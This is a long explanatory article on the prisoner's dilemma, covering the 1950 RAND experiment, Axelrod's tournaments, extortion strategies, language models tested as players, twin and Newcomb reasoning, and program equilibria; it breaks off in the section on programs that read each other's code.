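# The prisoner's dilemma: from the RAND experiment of 1950 to arguments about the AI race

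## The game and the first experiment at RAND

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between a move that serves both of them and a move that serves only the player who makes it. Each does better with the selfish move whatever the other does, yet if both make it, both are worse off than if neither had. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. Their field was game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Social scientists have since applied the game to arms races, pollution and public goods, and more recently people have used it to describe the race to build advanced AI.

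The story about prisoners came a few months after the game. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford in May 1950, so he wrote a one-page handout. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints the handout's terms. The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If one confesses and the other does not, the one who confesses gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

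Staying silent counts as cooperating, since the men are cooperating with each other and not with the police, and confessing counts as defecting. Most later writers replace the fines with points, so that a bigger number is always better. The point values used in Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983) are now standard. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

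| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting alone (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S for each player. Tucker's payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −2 also fit this pattern.

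If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's dominant move, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. Row does not have to guess Column's move or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, even know Column's payoffs. Column's position is the same, so both defect and each gets 1.

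Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. In each of the other three cells, a player can gain by switching to defection. Either player can go from 3 to 5 when both cooperate, and a lone cooperator can go from 0 to 1.

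Neither player, then, faces a hard choice. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, notes that each would still defect even if guaranteed that the other would cooperate. But defecting hurts the other player more than it helps the defector. If Column cooperates, Row gains 2 points by defecting and Column loses 3. If Column defects, Row gains 1 and Column loses 4. Column's defection has the same effect on Row, so when both defect, each loses more than they gain and ends up with 1 point instead of 3. Howard Raiffa, who studied the same game at the University of Michigan in 1950, said in an interview with Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that "two wise players do worse than two dumb players."

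### What the argument assumes

The reasoning is valid, but it holds only under conditions that many real situations do not meet. The condition most often forgotten is that the payoffs must already include everything the players care about, such as loyalty, guilt and fear of revenge. A payoff in game theory is a utility, and *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains that a higher one just means the player likes that outcome better. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that true examples are rare for this reason, since most people feel something for an accomplice. Suppose each player cares about the other's points as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each, an outcome where only one cooperates is worth 5, and mutual defection is worth 2. Cooperating is now the dominant move, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

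The players also have no way to bind themselves. Raiffa remarked that players who could talk beforehand and make binding agreements would agree to cooperate. Talk alone does not change the incentives, because a player who has promised to cooperate still gets 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, by breaking the promise. A contract with a penalty of 3 points for defecting would make cooperation the better choice in both cases, since a defector would then score 2 instead of 3 against a cooperator and −2 instead of 0 against another defector.

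There is only one round, so neither player can retaliate against a defection later. If play continues, the prospect of retaliation can be enough to support cooperation. The argument for defection also depends on holding Column's move fixed while comparing Row's two options. Amadae describes a reasoner who refuses to do this, believing that two people in the same position must reason alike and will therefore choose alike, which makes silence better. Most game theorists reject this reasoning for two separate people, though it is harder to dismiss when the players' choices really are linked.

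### Three games that look similar

People often use "prisoner's dilemma" for any situation in which cooperation is desirable but difficult. But ranking the same four payoffs differently produces games with quite different problems.

| Game | Order | T, R, P, S | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
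| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Defect | Defect |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If one hunter is waiting for the stag, the other does best to wait too, getting 5 rather than 3. If one has gone after hares, the other gets nothing by waiting. Both outcomes, stag together or hares apart, are Nash equilibria, and doubt about each other keeps the hunters from the better one. One of Amadae's imagined prisoners is in this position. He would gladly stay silent if he could be sure of his partner, and confesses only out of fear, so reassurance would solve his problem. It would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is sure of his partner's silence still does best to confess, which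 gets him 5.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and swerving counts as cooperating. Both drivers do worst if neither swerves, so each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and the two equilibria are the outcomes in which only one swerves. A little sympathy between the players can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. If the players in the original table count each other's points at half the value of their own, T becomes 5, R 4.5, S 2.5 and P 1.5, which is the order for chicken.

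Deadlock is a game in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so it poses no dilemma. For example, two states might each prefer both having a new missile to neither having one, so both build it. From outside, this can look just like a failure to cooperate, because both players also defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in how the players rank mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

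### One hundred rounds in January 1950

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real people would reach the Nash equilibrium when it paid so badly. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they chose the game because they expected it to be a demanding test. Their players were two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, who played the game 100 times and communicated only their choices. The payoffs were in cents and favoured Williams, whose payoff is the second number in each cell.

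| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Both men's payoffs followed the order T > R > P > S, so defecting was dominant for each in any single round. A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have given Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have given Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65.

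According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Only one breakdown of the rounds fits those totals and Alchian's winnings of 40 cents: 60 rounds of mutual cooperation, 18 in which only Alchian defected, 8 in which only Williams did, and 14 of mutual defection. This breakdown also gives Williams's winnings of 65 cents.

Both men wrote comments as they played. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect. Williams saw the value of cooperation sooner and began to cooperate. In a story printed by Econlib (2013), the mathematician also cooperates first, with Alchian "taking his sweet time about reciprocating". After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but Alchian resented getting half of what Williams got and still defected now and then. Williams would punish him on the next move. Williams wrote "The stinker" after one of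 these defections and "He can't stand success" elsewhere.

Alchian did not profit from acting on his grievance. The 18 rounds in which he alone defected earned him 9 cents more than cooperating would have, while the 22 rounds in which Williams defected left him 19 cents short of what mutual cooperation would have paid. Perhaps he was willing to pay something for a fairer split. If so, he cared about more than the cents in Flood and Dresher's table, and was not playing quite the game they had written down.

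Near the end, both realised that nobody could punish a defection in round 100, and Alchian worried about starting to defect before Williams did. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria, and for a principle of splitting the difference. In his published report, *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one, which describes Alchian and Williams's play fairly well.

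John Nash, then a young mathematician and a student of Tucker's, disagreed, and Flood printed his comments in the report. Nash wrote that the experiment was flawed because it amounted to "one large multimove game". A strategy in that game is a complete plan, including how to react to whatever the other player has done, and a player may defect in round 20 to send a message about round 21, so the hundred rounds are not separate tests of the single-round prediction. Nash conceded that in strict theory both players should still defect every time, but that conclusion depends on reasoning backwards from the last round, and a hundred rounds are too many for people to do that reliably. He thought one should expect roughly the behaviour suited to a game with no fixed end, plus "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He had already seen the results, so this was an explanation rather than a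 forecast. He also found it striking how inefficient the players had been at collecting the available money.

Nash proposed a better design, in which players would rotate partners and not learn what anyone else had chosen until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher thanked him for his comments but did not change their interpretation.

Nash had the stronger argument, and later experiments support it. *A Continuous Dilemma*, published in the *American Economic Review*, found almost no cooperation when players met for a single round and much more when the same pair kept playing. Other laboratories have recorded some cooperation in single rounds, so the rate depends on the experiment's design, but repetition reliably raises it. The pattern of play from 1950 also reappeared in a 1986 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, described in EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which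 35 people each played 25 ten-round games against changing opponents. With experience, they typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected.

One pair of players was enough to refute the claim that intelligent people who can read a payoff table will always defect from the start, but not to establish how common cooperation is or why these two cooperated. Flood and Dresher had no second pair playing a single round for comparison, the stakes were pennies, and the players were colleagues who would see each other again after the game.

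### Who named it

Tucker usually gets the credit for the name as well as the story, including from Hofstadter. But Tucker's handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", and Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García note that he did not use the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry once credited Tucker but has withdrawn the claim. Its October 2025 revision traces the first printed use to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Raiffa, and suggests that the mistake arose from a 1983 reprint of the handout that carried the phrase as a subtitle. Luce and Raiffa introduced the story as one already "known as the prisoner's dilemma", so someone had used the name before them, and it may have been Tucker in conversation.

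Credit for the game itself is not entirely settled either. The second of six examples in Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis is a game with the same structure, though he gave it no special emphasis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that Tucker's lecture was about the work of Nash, his student, rather than Flood and Dresher's. Raiffa, who had come up with the game independently, never claimed to have discovered it. He thought economists had "probably" known long before 1950 that choices that are best for each person can be bad for all of them.

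## Repeated play and Axelrod's tournaments

Nash's view that Alchian and Williams should, in strict theory, have defected in all hundred rounds rests on an argument called backward induction. Nothing comes after round 100, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect. In round 99, each can see that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so neither has any future cooperation to protect and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and to every round before it. With the standard payoffs, two players who follow this argument finish with 100 points each, instead of the 300 each they would get by cooperating in every round.

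The argument works only if both players know which round is the last and each is confident that the other will follow the logic all the way back. A player who defects in round 1 gains 2 points at once, but can lose 2 points in every later round if the opponent would have returned cooperation. David Kreps and three colleagues proved in 1982 that even a slight chance of facing such an opponent can make it rational to cooperate until near the end, which is much closer to what happened at RAND than constant defection.

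### When nobody knows which round is last

Most relationships have no announced last round. Game theorists usually model this with a continuation probability, w, the chance after each round that another will follow. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so a w of 0.9 gives ten rounds. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod also uses w to represent impatience, since a player who cares less about later points has the same reasons to defect as one who doubts there will be a later round.

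The definition of the repeated game also requires R to be higher than the average of T and S. Otherwise, the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's last move. In every round, Row faces either a cooperation or a defection, and because Column's later moves depend only on what Row does from then on, the best choice in each situation is the same every time it arises. Row therefore has only three plans to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating, where Row defects, cooperates to win Column back, and then defects again.

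| Row's plan against tit-for-tat | Expected total | w = 0.9 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − w) | 30 | 4.3 |
| Always defect | T + wP/(1 − w) | 14 | 5.4 |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + wS)/(1 − w²) | 26.3 | 5.5 |

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if w, the probability of another round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Both conditions have to hold, so tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself once w reaches 2/3. This threshold is modest, since a game with w = 2/3 lasts three rounds on average.

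Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself, but Axelrod concludes that no strategy is best regardless of the opponent. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is to always defect. Against someone who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, the best reply is to keep cooperating, provided w is high enough.

A more general result, the folk theorem, is so called because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it. If w is close enough to 1, the players can sustain any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than P, because the threat of a return to mutual defection deters both from deviating. The split can be unfair. For example, Row could cooperate in every round while Column defects in every second one, which gives Row an average of 1.5 and Column 4. Row would still accept this if the alternative was 1 in every round.

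Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of w, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. So repetition makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

Axelrod showed how cooperation could get started in a population of defectors. Suppose w is 0.9 and nearly everyone always defects, scoring 10 per match. A newcomer who plays tit-for-tat scores 9 against a defector (nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round) but 30 against another newcomer. If newcomers play a share p of their matches with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A cluster of defectors cannot take over a population of tit-for-tat players in the same way, because they would score 14 against the residents and 10 against each other, while the residents would score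 30 against each other.

### The two tournaments

None of this settles how to play against an opponent whose strategy is unknown. In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to send him computer programs for playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. He received 14, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added one that moved at random. Each program played exactly 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the standard payoffs, and the program with the highest average score won. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. In a 200-round game, two players who always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two who always defected would get 200.

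Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit-for-tat, which averaged 504 points. According to Hofstadter, the entries ran from four lines of code to 77, and Rapoport's was the shortest. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Every entrant knew that round 200 was the last, so backward induction implied that all the programs should defect from the start, but even those that only probed for weaknesses early on mostly scored lower as a result.

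A program called JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated. In one match against tit-for-tat, JOSS defected unprovoked in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated for that in round 8, and the two kept alternating defections until JOSS defected unprovoked again in round 25. From then on both defected in every round. JOSS won the match by 241 points to 236, which were very low scores for both programs.

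Axelrod found that a more forgiving strategy, tit-for-two-tats, would have won the tournament. It defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it.

Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so entrants could not plan around a known final round. Axelrod implemented this by drawing five match lengths in advance, from 63 to 308 rounds, and using them for every pair. Anyone could have submitted tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did, and he won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

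Tit-for-two-tats was among the entries this time and came 24th. Some contestants had learned from the first tournament that forgiveness helped a program score well, while others had learned to expect forgiving programs they could exploit. One program, called TESTER, defected in the first round to test the opponent's response, backed off if the opponent retaliated, and otherwise settled into defecting every other round. It did well against tit-for-two-tats, which never retaliated against this pattern, but finished only 46th.

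Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew with its score. Tit-for-tat led throughout. Harrington, the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice, increased its share for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs disappeared, Harrington declined too, and by generation 1,000 it had died out.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, and it retaliates at once, so an opponent gains little by continuing to defect. It is forgiving, because it retaliates only once for each defection, and it is clear enough for an opponent to work out that cooperating is the best response. But it can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won by doing nearly as well as its opponents in matches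 where both did well.

### How much depended on the field and the scoring

Axelrod's final tournament code is lost, but the programs from the second tournament survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running on modern computers and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so luck played some part in tit-for-tat's original win. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile.

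The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with it, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that computers had trained over many matches. These cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. The highest-placed original entry was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

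In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) kept the entries from the first tournament but changed the format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time, while the programs that originally came second and sixth won 30% and 25%.

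This is less damaging than it looks, because the two programs' advantage seems to come largely from knowing when the match would end, which Axelrod had ruled out by the second tournament. Each beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, which is exactly the score when one player cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. That margin is enough to win a final between nice programs.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports do, and tit-for-tat came last with no wins. But if players care only about finishing ahead, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and always defecting is the best strategy at any value of w. They are still right that winning one type of tournament does not make tit-for-tat a good general rule for dealing with people.

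### Mistakes

A more serious weakness is that tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each gets 5 and 0 alternately, for an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. However rare the mistakes, the average over a long enough match is 2.25, the same as if both players chose each move by tossing a coin.

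The victim of the first mistake would do better to ignore it. With w at 0.9, retaliating starts a sequence that earns the victim 26.3 points, while continuing to cooperate earns 30.

Generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections, chosen at random. With the standard payoffs, it can overlook up to one in three before exploiting it becomes profitable. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, that player scores 5 and defects again, while the other scores 0 and switches to defecting. Both then score 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake.

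Win-stay, lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation against a player who always defects, and averages half a point per round. It is also slightly exploitable with the standard payoffs. A deliberate defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so it raises the defector's expected score whenever the game might end before then.

How much mistakes hurt tit-for-tat depends on who else is playing. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a program would misread the opponent's last move, and tit-for-tat still won. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of each move being flipped, tit-for-tat lost first place and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. They point out that this is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known there would be mistakes.

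### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can fix how the two players' long-run average scores relate to each other, whatever the opponent does. Researchers had missed this in three decades of work on the game. The player does it by choosing the right probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of a round.

Suppose Row cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone and 7/26 after defecting alone, and never cooperates after mutual defection. In a long match, Row's average score will exceed 1 by three times as much as Column's does. Both average 1 if Column always defects, while Column gets about 1.9 and Row about 3.7 if Column always cooperates. If Column adjusts its play to raise its own score, it will therefore move towards full cooperation, which raises Row's score three times as much as its own.

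Column's defence is to refuse. Tit-for-tat does so automatically, because it keeps the two scores level, and Row's strategy allows level scores only at 1 each. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1. So extortion works on an opponent who adapts and will not hold out for a better deal, but it does poorly in a population where others use it too. Some strategies in Press and Dyson's family are instead generous and accept the larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. When Knight and colleagues expanded Axelrod's second tournament with a set of strategies including both kinds, a generous one came first and tit-for-tat came fourth.

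Axelrod had given players four pieces of advice: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The second and third have held up best, at least for long games, though reciprocity needs some added generosity when players can make mistakes. The other two have fared worse. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, studied 195 strategies and found that the winners were nice and reciprocal but also clever, adaptable and slightly envious. The clever programs of 1980 failed because they drew wrong conclusions about their opponents, which is less of a problem for a strategy trained on thousands of matches. Lacking envy is a weakness because an extortionate strategy does best against a player who doesn't mind scoring less than its opponent.

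### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun testing large language models in the game, usually by describing the payoffs and the history of play in a prompt and asking for the next move. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Gao and Raffo tested five small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, over 100 rounds. They set T at 4 rather than 5 and called the moves "blue" and "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

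In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing, as the theory of repeated games suggests. The models did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when partners changed, 50% of the time versus 28%. The comparison is imperfect because the changing partners, unlike the fixed ones, also had no memory of earlier rounds.

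Larger and newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games that mostly lasted ten rounds, and told them when the game would end. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso presents these figures sometimes as rates for the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes as rates for a group of ten cooperation games. The two models also faced different opponents, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played each other. This cannot explain the whole gap, since Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round, before it had seen any move by its opponent, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated less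 than 3% of the time in every round.

Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. In the tenth round, when nobody could retaliate, it still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, much as in the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described. Affonso suggests that training may have led Anthropic's models to treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but grants that they may just not be applying backward induction.

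How often a developer's earlier models cooperate is a poor predictor of how often its later ones will. Cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. At OpenAI it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but was 48% for the larger GPT-5.4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as people over 100 rounds, while GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

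The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time in an ordinary single-round game. Most cooperated when told that the other player was similar to them, but some cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences rather than their similarities. Affonso used neutral letters for the moves and planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal, but did not do so on any scale, so Affonso's cooperation rates may not carry over to other prompts.

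## Playing against a copy or a program that can read yours

In a single round, the case for defecting assumes that the other player's move stays fixed while Row compares two options. That assumption is harder to accept if the other player is a copy of Row, who will choose whatever Row chooses. It is wrong if each player submits a program that can read the other's before moving.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

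Suppose Column is an exact copy of Row, with the same memories and habits of thought, facing the same choice in an identical room. They cannot communicate. The argument for cooperating runs as follows:

1. Row and Column will choose alike, since they reason in the same way from the same facts.
2. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
3. Row gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection.
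4. So Row should cooperate.

According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), Anatol Rapoport, who later won Axelrod's tournaments, argued in the 1960s that any two players who know each other to be rational could reason like this.

Critics usually accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. They reply that Row's choice has no effect on whether Column, in the other room, cooperates or defects. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff either way, so Row should defect, even while expecting Column to do the same. The game theorist Ken Binmore regards the symmetry argument as a fallacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his extended rebuttal of 1994.

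The two sides disagree about how to rate an act. Causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory rates it by the outcome to expect given that one performs it, taking into account anything the act reveals about things it cannot affect. Suppose Column's choice matches Row's with probability p, whichever move Row makes. An evidential reasoner expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, from defecting, so this reasoner cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

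| Chance of a match (p) | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

A causal reasoner uses the same estimate of Column's move for both options. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so defecting is always better by 1 + q points, whatever the value of p.

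Evidential reasoners can point out that two copies who reason evidentially get 3 points each, while two who reason causally get 1 each. Causal reasoners reply that each cooperator gave up 2 points by not defecting, since the other was going to cooperate anyway.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Philosophers were already having this argument about Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction when you choose.

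Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can defect by taking $1,000 or cooperate by declining it, and declining gives the other prisoner $1 million. A prisoner therefore gets $1,001,000 for defecting alone, $1 million if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect and nothing for cooperating alone. This is the ranking of payoffs that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

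Each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it. He may also get $1 million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. This is the same as Newcomb's problem, except that his million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction of his own. But one way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica doesn't have to be perfect, and the other prisoner can serve as a rough one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other is the predictor.

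With Lewis's payoffs, a very rough replica is enough. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating once the chance that both players choose alike exceeds 50.05%, because a prisoner's own choice changes their payoff by only $1,000, while the other's choice changes it by a million. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 71%, because defecting gains a player 1 or 2 points, while the other's cooperation is worth 3 or 4.

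Lewis himself would defect however alike the players were. Some philosophers deny that the puzzles are the same. José Luis Bermúdez, for example, objects that a player who treats the other as a replica has ruled out the outcomes in which only one defects, and that those outcomes make the dilemma puzzling. His objection holds for perfect replicas, but Lewis's argument needs only imperfect ones. If the players have a 75% chance of making the same choice, all four outcomes are still possible.

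### Hofstadter's twenty friends

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes a trial Hofstadter ran in 1983 to see whether clever people would accept the symmetry argument. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single move, which would count against all nineteen others, with the standard payoffs in dollars. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He thought that reasoning, like arithmetic, must lead everyone to the same answer, so each player only had to choose the move that would pay most if everyone made it. He called this way of reasoning superrationality.

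Most of them defected. Five of the first seven to reply defected, including Axelrod and the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Hofstadter suggested extrapolating from these seven to a final result of about 14 defectors and 6 cooperators. With that split, each defector would collect $43 and each cooperator $15.

A contributor to *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that defecting was correct in this group because none of the friends reasoned as Hofstadter hoped. A player who accepts the symmetry argument is in effect choosing only for the people who also accept it. If everyone who rejects it defects, at least seven of the other nineteen players must accept it before cooperating pays, since seven cooperating partners are worth $21 and universal defection is worth $19. Bright players are therefore not enough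 for Hofstadter's argument to work. Experiments with real twins do not support it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that twins cooperate more often than strangers, but that nobody seems to think they do so because of this reasoning.

Functional decision theory is a third approach. It is one of the logical decision theories, which, as the Alignment Forum's page on *Newcomb's Problem* notes, dispute the case for taking both boxes. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. Row and an exact copy run the same procedure, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Evidential reasoning gives the same advice, but for a different reason. If two strangers tended to make the same choice only because they had drunk the same coffee, an evidential reasoner might still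 cooperate, while functional decision theory would recommend defecting because drinking the same coffee doesn't make them run the same procedure.

Nobody has a precise test for when two players run the same procedure. An exact copy of a player clearly runs the same one, but it is less clear whether two people who have read the same game theory textbook do. If the procedure includes every detail of how a person thinks, almost no two people share one, and according to the theory, they should defect. If it just means reasoning carefully about the game, many people share it and should cooperate. The theory is therefore clearest about copies and much less helpful about people like Hofstadter's friends.

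### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player writes a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described the simplest cooperative program, now called CliqueBot, in the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

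Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, because Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does, whereas a twin's choice only matches Row's. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games, similar to the one for repeated play. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, the players can reach any payoffs their independent strategies can produce, provided each gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1.

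CliqueBot is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would get 1 point each.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this by having the program base its move on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

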